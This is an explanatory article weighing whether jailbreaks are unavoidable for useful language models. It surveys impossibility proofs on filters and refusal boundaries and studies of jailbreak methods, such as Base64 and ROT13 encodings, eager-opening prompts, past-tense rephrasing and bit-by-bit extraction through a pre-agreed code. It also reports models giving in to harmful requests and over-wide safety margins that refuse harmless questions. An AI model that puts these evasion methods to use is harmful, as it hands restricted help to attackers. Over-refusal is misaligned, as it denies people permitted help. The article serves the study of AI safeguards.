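# Whether jailbreaks are unavoidable for any useful language model

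## The argument and what it sets out to prove

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. In the early years of chatbots, a user could jailbreak a model by telling it to ignore its safety instructions, as Quanta Magazine recounted in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). Developers block these methods when they learn of them, but users keep finding others.

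According to a widely repeated argument, the contest between attackers and defenders has no end. The reasoning is that a useful model has to understand the language in which attackers disguise their requests and have the knowledge they want. Its safety then depends on a boundary learned from examples, and a learned boundary always misclassifies some requests. The conclusion that jailbreaks are "unavoidable" can mean that some input makes the model fail, that attackers can find such an input with the resources they have, or that finding it does serious harm. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support the next.

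### How a chat model comes to refuse

To build a chat model, developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token, a fragment of text about four characters long, over an enormous body of writing. The network learns from all of it, "good and bad", as Vassilev (2025) notes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. After pretraining, the model will continue nearly any text, including text that begins with a dangerous question. To curb this, developers then use refusal training, in which they train the model further on requests paired with the responses they want, some of them refusals. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, use the term "restricted behaviors" for whatever a developer trains a model to avoid.

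Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's safeguards, which include refusal training, classifiers, and monitoring of past usage for patterns of misuse.

As a harmless example, suppose a public library runs a chat assistant for readers of detective novels. The assistant knows the plots, and its one rule is that it must not reveal the murderer. It should refuse to answer "Who killed the colonel?" but should answer "When did this book come out?" If we treat every possible message as a point in a space, the refusal boundary is the line that separates the messages the assistant answers from those it refuses.

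The boundary between the requests an assistant answers and those it refuses can be wrong in two directions. A missed request is one that the library considers dangerous but the assistant answers. For example, a reader might ask for the signed letter of apology that the killer would send to the colonel's widow, and the assistant might write it with the right name at the bottom. If it signed the wrong name, the letter would not count as a jailbreak. A false refusal occurs when the assistant refuses a harmless request, such as who published the book, because it resembles other questions about "who" did something. Wei and colleagues apply a similar standard for jailbreaks, and count an attack as successful only when the answer is on topic. If a model explains bath bombs to someone who asked about bombs, they label the result "unclear".

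Some requests, called dual-use requests, cannot be sorted into harmless and harmful because the same words can serve either purpose. "How do the clues in chapter three point to the culprit?" may come from a student who has finished the novel or from a reader who is still on chapter four. Vassilev's example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a question about history, a question about academic cryptography or a request for attack instructions.

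A model learns its refusal boundary from examples. It represents each piece of text internally as an embedding, a list of numbers, and training adjusts the model until it separates the examples it should refuse from those it should answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company revised a written account of allowed and disallowed content, developed new training data from it, retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and checked that the classifier still caught harmful requests. The examples determine where the boundary lies near them, but its position elsewhere depends on how the model generalises.

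A developer can also shift the line by deliberately refusing a band of probably harmless requests to catch dangerous ones near them. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Users noticed the change. In June 2026, the question "What is protein?" caused the system to switch a reporter to a less capable model, as Understanding AI described in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

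### The argument, step by step

No single publication seems to set out the whole argument. Its parts are scattered over theorems, security essays and company announcements, and put together they run like this:

1. A useful model understands adversarial language: fiction, role-play, code, rare dialects and the other forms in which an attacker can disguise a request.
2. A useful model holds dangerous knowledge, because much of what serves harmless purposes serves harmful ones too.
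3. Its safety therefore rests on a learned refusal boundary, since neither incomprehension nor ignorance protects it.
4. The space of possible inputs is continuous and vast, so training examples cover almost none of it.
5. A learned boundary in such a space always misclassifies some dangerous inputs.
6. Jailbreaks are therefore unavoidable for any useful model.

The premise about language goes back at least to *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship*, in which Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue that filtering by meaning is limited because models are good at following instructions. The more kinds of instruction a model can carry out, the more ways there are to ask it for the same content. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) give everyday examples in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*. A chatbot that declines a question may tell a story containing the same details, or may accept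 the request when someone draws it as ASCII art. *Mission Impossible* (2024) gives a statistical version of the premise about knowledge, in which the training text for any harmful concept naturally contains so much harmful material that no hand-built collection of safe responses can outweigh it.

The conclusion in the third step follows only if every safeguard works by reading the request or the answer. A safeguard can also check who is asking. The library could ask for proof that a reader has finished the book, and Anthropic does something similar when it gives selected organisations a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, called Claude Mythos 5. Such checks can also fail, but for different reasons, and a theorem about learned boundaries does not apply to them.

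Everyone agrees that the input space is vast. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) compares jailbreaks with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. AlexNet, an early image classifier, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 levels. That makes 256^(224×224×3) possible inputs, a number more than 360,000 digits long. Nobody can check them all, and the possible inputs to a language model multiply with every added token. The claim that the input space is continuous is harder to defend. Text comes in separate symbols, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes the input space as "discrete and virtually infinite". Embeddings lie in a continuous space, but a person typing a prompt can reach only the points that correspond to some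 text.

Even an infinite set can be sorted without error, as a one-line rule does for even and odd whole numbers. The misclassification step therefore has to assume that no rule simple enough for a model to learn exactly separates dangerous requests from safe ones. It must also assume that the model is useful, in the sense that it answers many questions, because a library assistant that refuses every message never lets a dangerous request through.

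### Three conclusions that often run together

The existence claim is that every useful language model, taken as a complete system with its safeguards, answers at least one dangerous request. The search claim adds that attackers can find such a request with the resources they have. The harm claim adds that the answer gives them serious help they could not get elsewhere. Each claim includes the one before it, so refuting the existence claim would refute all three, but proving it would not establish the other two.

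In a single sentence, Vassilev infers from his main theorem that some prompts will evade any policy and draw out information that attackers can misuse to harm others. He also notes that the proof does not show how to construct such a prompt. NIST, the US standards institute where he works, concluded in its June 2026 announcement of the result that no finite set of guardrails withstands every prompt, but that defenders can still aim to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

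A jailbreak can exist and still be very hard to find. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing* (2026), considers whole campaigns of prompts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *Q* independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*Q*, which is close to *Qp* while that product is small. With *p* at one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. With *p* at one in a thousand trillion, the chance is about three in a trillion. Jailbreaks exist in both cases, but only the first case is a practical concern. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent and the formula can understate their chances.

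The measured cost of breaking safeguards also differs between models. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ran identical tests on the safeguards of four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Safeguards that withstand one test may still have missed some requests. But the result does show that the claim "every model has jailbreaks", even if true, leaves out a difference in cost that matters a great deal to an attacker with $300.

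The search claim can also be true where the harm claim is false. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The finding led to the model's brief suspension that month. When Anthropic repeated the work, every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so the jailbreak had revealed nothing that wasn't already available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that outcome, but others can easily repeat the comparison.

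Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that keeps these matters apart, in *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework* (2026). It gives one score for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and another for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today it scores zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

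All three claims also depend on the set *D*, which nobody has defined precisely. Researchers can define a successful attack on an image classifier as a small change to a picture that flips its label. "Harmful" output has no such formal definition, as *Position* points out, so a claim that every model answers some harmful request is only as precise as its list of harms.

### Three meanings of "universal"

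The word "universal" adds to the confusion because it can describe a model that handles any language or any task. Premises about what a useful model "must" understand tend to come close to requiring this, although a model can be very useful without understanding every dialect and cipher.

It can also describe the scope of the conclusion, which is that every useful model fails on some input. This could be true even if the input were different for each model and each input unlocked only one trivial thing.

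A universal jailbreak is one method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines it as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user use a model as if it had no safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. Proving that all models have jailbreaks therefore doesn't prove that any model has a universal one. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic expected many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones, and knew of no universal jailbreak.

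### Who holds the view, and how strongly

In July 2023, after researchers had shown how to generate attack strings automatically, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that he did not think anyone would ever fully secure language models against this kind of attack. He gave this opinion in one sentence at the end of a blog post, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*. His 2026 essay with Barath Raghavan makes a narrower claim in one respect, because it concerns current models. They write that general safeguards are "impossible with today's LLMs" and that resistance calls for "fundamental advances in AI science", which leaves room for a different kind of model. Both pieces use the term prompt injection, which often means taking control of a model by planting instructions in text it reads. Goertzel treats that as a separate problem from coaxing something dangerous out of a model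 that is otherwise following its instructions.

Others claim to have proofs. Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024), in *Jailbreak Paradox*, argue that no one can build a perfect jailbreak classifier and that a weaker model cannot catch every jailbreak of a stronger one. Their argument assumes that no fixed, deterministic definition of alignment exists. Their introduction also goes further than their theorem on classifiers, which is only that some models will always lack a strong classifier. *Mission Impossible* contains a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", which also depends on stated assumptions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* quotes another theorem, according to which suitable prompts can still bring out behaviours that training has made rare but not removed.

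Vassilev comes closest to making the full argument. He reasons that models have learned both good and bad, that guardrails restrict access, and that language is endlessly ambiguous, so some prompt will always get past the guardrails. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. But the statement he proves uncheckable is about the length of the programs that can print a given prompt, and the proof doesn't connect that length to whether the prompt is dangerous.

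Anthropic, which sells the models in question, made three claims of differing strength about preventing jailbreaks in June 2026. At the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible". Three days later, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it said only that it suspected perfect resistance was "not currently possible" for any provider. By 30 June, it was saying that making any AI model fully robust was "probably impossible". The second claim is about the current state of the art, while the other two are about what can ever be done. The company offered no proof for any of them. Its stated aim was to make the remaining jailbreaks narrow, or so slow and costly that monitoring catches them first.

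Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on combining neural networks with formal logic, agreed that month that perfect resistance does not exist, just as no house is impossible to burgle. But he disputes that everything must rest on a learned boundary. In his design, the neural network produces an answer, the system holds back anything that looks risky, and separate checks work out what the answer would make possible before the user sees it. Any check can flag an answer, but none can clear one merely by finding nothing wrong. He does not promise that the design would catch everything.

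## Must a useful model understand language that its safety training does not cover?

Refusal training uses far less text than pretraining, so any useful model will almost certainly understand phrasings that its refusal training never included. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that the model understands a request in an unfamiliar form well enough to carry it out, yet fails to refuse it as it would have refused the plain version.

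### Two causes of failure

The usual explanation of why this happens comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes. They called one competing objectives. A developer trains the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. For instance, the prompt may ask the model to open its reply in an eager tone. The opening is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. After writing it, the model tends to go on and answer, because refusals rarely follow eager openings in ordinary writing. GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the researchers' harmful prompts when asked to open this way, and 6 per cent when asked to open with a plain greeting.

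They called the other cause mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that its refusals do not cover. The clearest case was Base64, a standard code that turns data into letters and digits, which GPT-4 had apparently learned to read in pretraining. GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of the harmful prompts in plain English, and 34 per cent when both the request and the answer were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent in Base64, because it could not understand most of the encoded prompts.

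Greater ability did not make every attack easier. One role-play prompt, popular online at the time, was tested with 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. It worked on 97 per cent of them with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75 per cent with GPT-4. Claude v1.3 refused every time, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, and it even refused a harmless question put in the same role-play prompt. Other attacks still worked on Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded on each model. On 317 new requests, at least one of the three best attacks worked on 96 per cent with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude.

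These models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same diagnosis to combinations of disguises that a model resists when each is used alone.

Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve either problem, since each new ability adds to what safety training has to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. This standard is demanding, but it doesn't imply that the problem is insoluble. A model would meet the standard if it used its full understanding to decide whether to answer.

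### What universal computation adds

The premise also has a mathematical form. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an endless tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any computation. If a prompted language model can imitate every Turing machine, then it can follow any code, however strange, given the right instructions.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed this for an actual product, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a Lag system, a very simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it looks at the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB, so every part of the string eventually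 reaches the front. They proved that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They then wrote a single system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and checked that Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

The result depends on an unusual way of running the model. The string can grow without limit, far beyond what the model can read at once, and each output is added to the far end. The model must also choose its most probable output every time, so that the same symbols always give the same output. Some rules must produce two symbols instead of one, because otherwise the string could never grow and the system would be a weaker machine, with only as much memory as its input takes up.

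Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a more general result about a less realistic model. They constructed a single transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, that can compute any computable function *φ* when given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program for *φ* in a small instruction language. Given this prompt followed by any input *x*, the transformer records the program's steps one by one until it reaches *φ*(*x*).

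The researchers designed this transformer rather than training it. They assumed exact arithmetic, an attention mechanism that picks out the best-matching tokens instead of blending all of them, and room for as many written steps as the program needs. The numbers inside the network also need more digits as the input and running time grow, but only logarithmically. The theorem therefore shows that such a transformer exists, but not whether training ever produces one.

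Neither result shows that an attacker can make a model do whatever they want, even if the model can follow any code. Even if the library's assistant, which must not reveal the murderer, is universal in this sense, a reader who writes a program that makes it print "the doctor" has supplied the answer themselves. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, but nobody can program one to print the ending of a novel they haven't read. Attackers want what the model learned in training, whereas both proofs treat the model only as a machine for following rules. A program that behaves like the assistant without its refusals does exist, but the obvious way to write it is to include the model's billions of parameters, and a reader who has those can run the model directly.

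A model can be computationally universal and still refuse prompts. The proof requires Gemini to follow 2,027 rules under one system prompt, so the proof would still hold if Gemini refused any number of other prompts.

The results do support the claim that attackers will not run out of codes to teach a model, so a developer who tries to include every disguise in the training data will never finish. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) found that attacks with made-up codes worked better on stronger models. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model that has decoded a request then complies with it.

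### Understanding as a defence

Understanding a language that its safety training does not cover could help a model recognize harmful requests in that language. Similarly, a pharmacist who reads Latin can tell when a stranger is asking for morphine in Latin, and she refuses.

ROT13 is a simple code that shifts each letter by 13 places. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not follow it reliably, but they expected that a later model might, which would give attackers another way around its safety training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example from a later model, o1. A user asked in ROT13 how to take payments for an adult website so that the police could not trace them, and told the model not to print the decoded message. The model decoded it in its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. It noted there that the user wanted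 to avoid the police and was "effectively tricking me", and it refused. The example shows that a model can read a code and refuse a request written in it, but OpenAI chose it to illustrate its method, so it does not show how often the method works.

OpenAI trained o1 on the text of its safety rules. Ordinary refusal training gives a model examples of requests to refuse, and the model has to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI instead had a model write answers with the relevant rules in its prompt, then trained on the reasoning and answers with the rules removed, so that the model learned to recall the rules unaided. A second model with access to the rules scored the answers in a further round of training. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than its earlier GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training carried over to situations unlike those in the examples.

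Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to trick. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked passage. The attacker controlled this passage and used it to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed strength the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. The results were similar when the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

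Forty people also tried to get forbidden content out of o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest. The model was harder to jailbreak at the highest level, but a determined person can still make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

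Letting the model reason longer did not help against an attacking program that could freely rephrase ordinary misuse requests. The program usually removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information on the same subject. The grader counted an informative answer as a successful attack, although the answer might not break OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the safety rules to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to a strange case, but it doesn't fill gaps in the law. For a model to be robust, they argue, someone has to write adequate rules, and the model has to know them, tell instructions apart from other text, and apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments concern only the last of these abilities.

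The pharmacist also has advantages that a chatbot may lack. She can ask for a prescription, and she remembers the stranger who came in an hour ago with a different story, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can often start a new conversation after each refusal. Con artists still fool experts now and then. The comparison makes it plausible that a mind can understand a request and decline it, but gives no reason to expect it to succeed every time.

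Later work has found that the benefit of reasoning depends on certain conditions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning makes small open models more robust too, but that it makes models less robust if the intermediate reasoning becomes accessible. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and proposes that it helps more the closer the components of an attack are to the training data. If so, reasoning helps least where the text is least familiar, which is where mismatched generalisation is worst. The same paper suggests that light training on attacked data would make extra reasoning help more.

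Training in reasoning can even undo a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions given further training on harmless problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, while the reasoning versions complied with 60 to 95 per cent. The requests did not need to be disguised, because the models' own reasoning led them to comply.

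*REFLECTOR* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models with strong mathematics scores remained highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. Its own method made a model substantially safer by training it to reflect on its answer as it writes, starting from only 1,500 examples. Studies may disagree partly because they use different attacks. According to *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), studies that find reasoning weakens safety often use attacks designed for reasoning models, while studies that find it helps use general attacks. The difference in training also matters. OpenAI taught o1 to use its reasoning to apply safety rules, which the mathematics and programming problems in *Self-Jailbreaking* did not teach.

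### When the target is more capable than the attacker

If understanding helps the defender, a model should become harder to trick as it becomes more capable than the people or programs trying to trick it. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with language models as both attackers and targets. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that these would cooperate, then had them attack 29 targets, for more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using four published methods that imitate human attackers. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers recorded the share of requests for which at least one try worked. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

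More capable models were both better attackers and, in general, harder targets. To express the gap in ability, the researchers convert each exam score *p* into its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and subtract the target's figure from the attacker's. If *δ* is this gap and *s* is the success rate, the median trend is

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

On a graph this makes an S-shaped curve, and the success rate of attacks falls quickly once the target is more capable than the attacker. The researchers used the formula to forecast the following success rates for a human attacker, assuming that a person would score 89.8 per cent on the exam.

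| Target's exam score | Gap *δ* | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

No human attackers took part, so the forecast assumes that an exam score is a fair measure of a person's skill at manipulation. The attacking models' success did correlate with their exam results, more strongly in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering. Among the defending models, four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack much better than their exam scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to intensive safety training. The Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests. If safety training alone can have so large an effect, some of the apparent benefit of ability may come from the extra safety work that goes into newer models.

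Attackers will also become more capable over time. They can use a newly released open model against an older product, which shifts the gap in ability in their favour. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that reasoning models can jailbreak weaker models and, in some cases, models of their own generation. A small model with special training may also be a far better attacker than its exam score suggests. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attack models with only a billion parameters that succeeded against much larger targets.

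A model's size is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. *JailBound* (2026) tested several sizes of model from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma series and found that a middle-sized model in each series was easier to jailbreak than both smaller and larger ones.

When an attack gets through, a more capable model gives the attacker a better answer. Disguising a request tends to make the answer worse, because the model has to spend effort on the disguise. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. More capable models lost less, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks. Most of these jailbreaks do not defeat the classifiers that protect current products, so the results concern the quality of an answer, not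 the chance of getting one.

### Whether better training could close the gap

Some jailbreaks succeed even though the model understands enough to refuse, because its training has not connected that understanding firmly enough to its behaviour. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that some jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal for refusal while leaving its internal judgement of harm largely intact. A safeguard that reads this judgement directly did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated safety classifier, across several kinds of jailbreak.

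Researchers have since tried to strengthen the connection. *HARC* (2026) finds that the two signals diverge in certain layers of a network, and proposes training that couples them. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) traces another failure to what happens after the model starts answering, when new text quickly overwrites the internal signal of harmful intent. It also treats this failure as correctable through training. The training method seems to matter independently of the examples. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared three methods on three models and found that the method affected how the network computes a refusal.

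The coverage of ordinary safety training can be uneven. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that refusals carry over well between languages and to some codes, but often fail when a request is rephrased in the past tense. The researchers suspect that this is because a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly but has to represent different tenses differently. Further training on past-tense examples solved the problem, but developers can fix a gap this way only if they know about it.

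Consistency training is more general. It teaches a model to respond to a disguised prompt as it would to the plain one. The training target is the model's own response to the plain prompt, so nobody has to write new refusals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared two forms of it. Matching the model's written answers defended better against jailbreaks, while matching its internal activity barely changed how often it refused harmless requests.

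This evidence suggests that mismatched generalisation results from particular training methods. Researchers have narrowed several of the gaps, and neither universality theorem implies that refusal must generalise less widely than understanding. But no method described here has closed the gap for every way of disguising a request, and no finite set of tests could prove that one had.

Competing objectives may be harder to remove. Wei and colleagues trace them to the training of chat models, which rewards a model for staying close to its pretrained behaviour even while it learns to refuse. They suggest that a full solution might require building human values into pretraining. That could remove the conflict between continuing a text and refusing, but it would not settle the cases in which Zaremba and colleagues found that longer reasoning made no difference. In those cases, the model understood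 the request, but the rules were unclear about whether it should answer.

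## What a filter weaker than the model cannot catch

If a model's own refusals are unreliable, a developer can add a filter, usually a safety classifier, that checks prompts before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Filters are popular partly because developers can change them without retraining the model. Several papers offer proofs that such filters must fail, but each proof makes assumptions about what the filter can read or compute and doesn't apply to filters that don't meet them.

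### Programs that no filter can predict

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish filters of form from filters of meaning. A filter of form might block any answer that contains a word on a list, while a filter of meaning might block any answer that explains how to commit tax fraud, however it is worded. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter of meaning can judge all text correctly, because text can include computer programs and no general method can work out what every program will do.

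If the library's assistant can also write programs, the library may want to block every program that would print the murderer's name. But someone could take any program *Q*, switch off its output, and add a last line that prints the name. The new program prints the name if and only if *Q* finishes. A filter that judged every program correctly would therefore reveal whether *Q* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine that for all programs. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

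These proofs concern idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers. A program with limited memory either finishes or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever, so a filter could in principle run it until it did one or the other. But a program with just 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so this may take more computing than anyone could ever do. Glukhov and colleagues point to malware detection, where predicting what a hostile program will do is still hard in practice.

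Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A cautious filter can catch every harmful program by blocking any program it can't verify as harmless, but it will also block many harmless ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that computational limits count against a general procedure for certifying AI systems but don't make every restricted system hard to verify. The library could also stop its assistant from writing programs.

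### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result that holds even when texts have limited length. They reason that a reversible code preserves meaning, so a filter that forbids a text *x* should also forbid the encoded text *g*(*x*) whenever the user knows how to undo *g*. They assume that the model can apply any code a user describes, and that the filter can't tell which codes the user knows. Under these assumptions, the filter must permit every text or none.

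To prove this, suppose the filter permits a text *a* and forbids a text *b*. A code could swap *a* and *b* and leave all other texts unchanged. A user who knows this code can decode *a* into *b*, so the filter should have forbidden *a* too, which contradicts the assumption. In the library, a reader might ask the assistant to say "It looks like rain" if the doctor did it and "It looks fine" if he didn't. A filter that reads only the answer would see only a remark about the weather. Two permitted answers are enough to extract any text, one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, "the doctor" would take 80 questions.

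The result depends heavily on what counts as forbidden. In the theorem, the filter has to block any text that could carry a forbidden meaning to someone under any code. A wartime censor held to that standard would have had to stop every letter. A practical filter only has to judge what an answer probably means to the user who asked for it, and the prompt is good evidence of that. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover filters that read the prompt and the answer together. The user has to explain the weather code to the assistant, and a filter that reads the explanation can block the request. A user could instead write the explanation as a complicated program, which brings back the difficulty of predicting what programs do, but a cautious filter could refuse those programs as well.

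An attacker also rarely knows the forbidden text in advance, so they usually can't choose a code that turns it into a natural sentence. Most general-purpose codes produce gibberish. A filter can refuse gibberish, but it would then also refuse people who want help with ciphers or unusual file formats.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a much stricter defence, in which the system may return only sentences from an approved list, with gaps for details such as names and dates. An encrypted text is very unlikely to match an entry on the list. If the developer restricts requests in the same way, users can no longer explain a code to the model. But a lookup table could then replace the model, and the system would be far less useful.

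Even strict filters can miss a request that arrives in harmless pieces. If a filter stops a model from naming the murderer in a mystery novel, a reader could ask in separate conversations where each suspect was at the time of the murder, and work out the answer by elimination. The attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, though, and often doesn't. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

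### The Jailbreak Paradox

The claims in *Jailbreak Paradox* about classifiers and weaker models both depend on how Rao and colleagues define strength. They call a classifier "strong" if it has arbitrarily good accuracy, and they argue that some models will always lack such a classifier.

The proof of the claim about classifiers starts with the most powerful model that attackers can still jailbreak, where power means accuracy and alignment over all possible inputs. If this model had a strong classifier, a developer could combine the two into a system that gives a safe reply whenever the classifier detects a jailbreak. The combined system would be more powerful than the original model, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the most powerful. The proof's conclusion is that the original model has no strong classifier.

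The conclusion does not follow, because the original model was the most powerful only among models that attackers can jailbreak. If the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combined system, so it falls outside that group and can be more powerful than the original without contradiction.

If the classifier is only nearly perfect, the combined system may stay in the group. But then the proof works only if the group has a most powerful member, and Rao and colleagues don't show that it does. There may always be a slightly better model, just as there is always a larger whole number. Applying the proof to the most powerful model of all doesn't help, because the proof would then rest on the assumption that attackers can jailbreak even that model, which is close to the claim it is meant to establish.

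The claim about weaker models depends on the definition of "stronger". One model Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well at every task and better at one or more. Rao and colleagues pick a task at which the dominated model is worse, and infer that this model can't distinguish harmless requests for that task from jailbreaks. But a model can be worse at a task and still detect requests that misuse it. The claim also doesn't apply to a safety classifier that detects jailbreaks better than the main model does, because the main model does not dominate it.

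Rao and colleagues' thought experiment is more convincing than either proof. A model that knows Tamil might spot a jailbreak written in Tamil that a model that never learned the language cannot. They tried three Tamil jailbreaks on three models and asked each model to judge all the responses. GPT-4o correctly judged all six responses from the two weaker models, but only one of its own three. Llama-2, which barely understood Tamil, judged none correctly. The test illustrates the idea, but nine responses are too few to establish it, and they label the paper a work in progress.

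### Filters with less computing time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove something close to the intuition about Tamil, but with computing time in place of language. They first published the proof in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, then published a revised version in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

In this setting, a filter reads each prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the model. The filter must let through nearly all of a large supply of innocent prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Its builders may test the model on prompts of their choice, but the filter cannot use the model's internal workings and has much less computing time than the model. The limit on computing time is realistic, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. Llama Guard 4,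 a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

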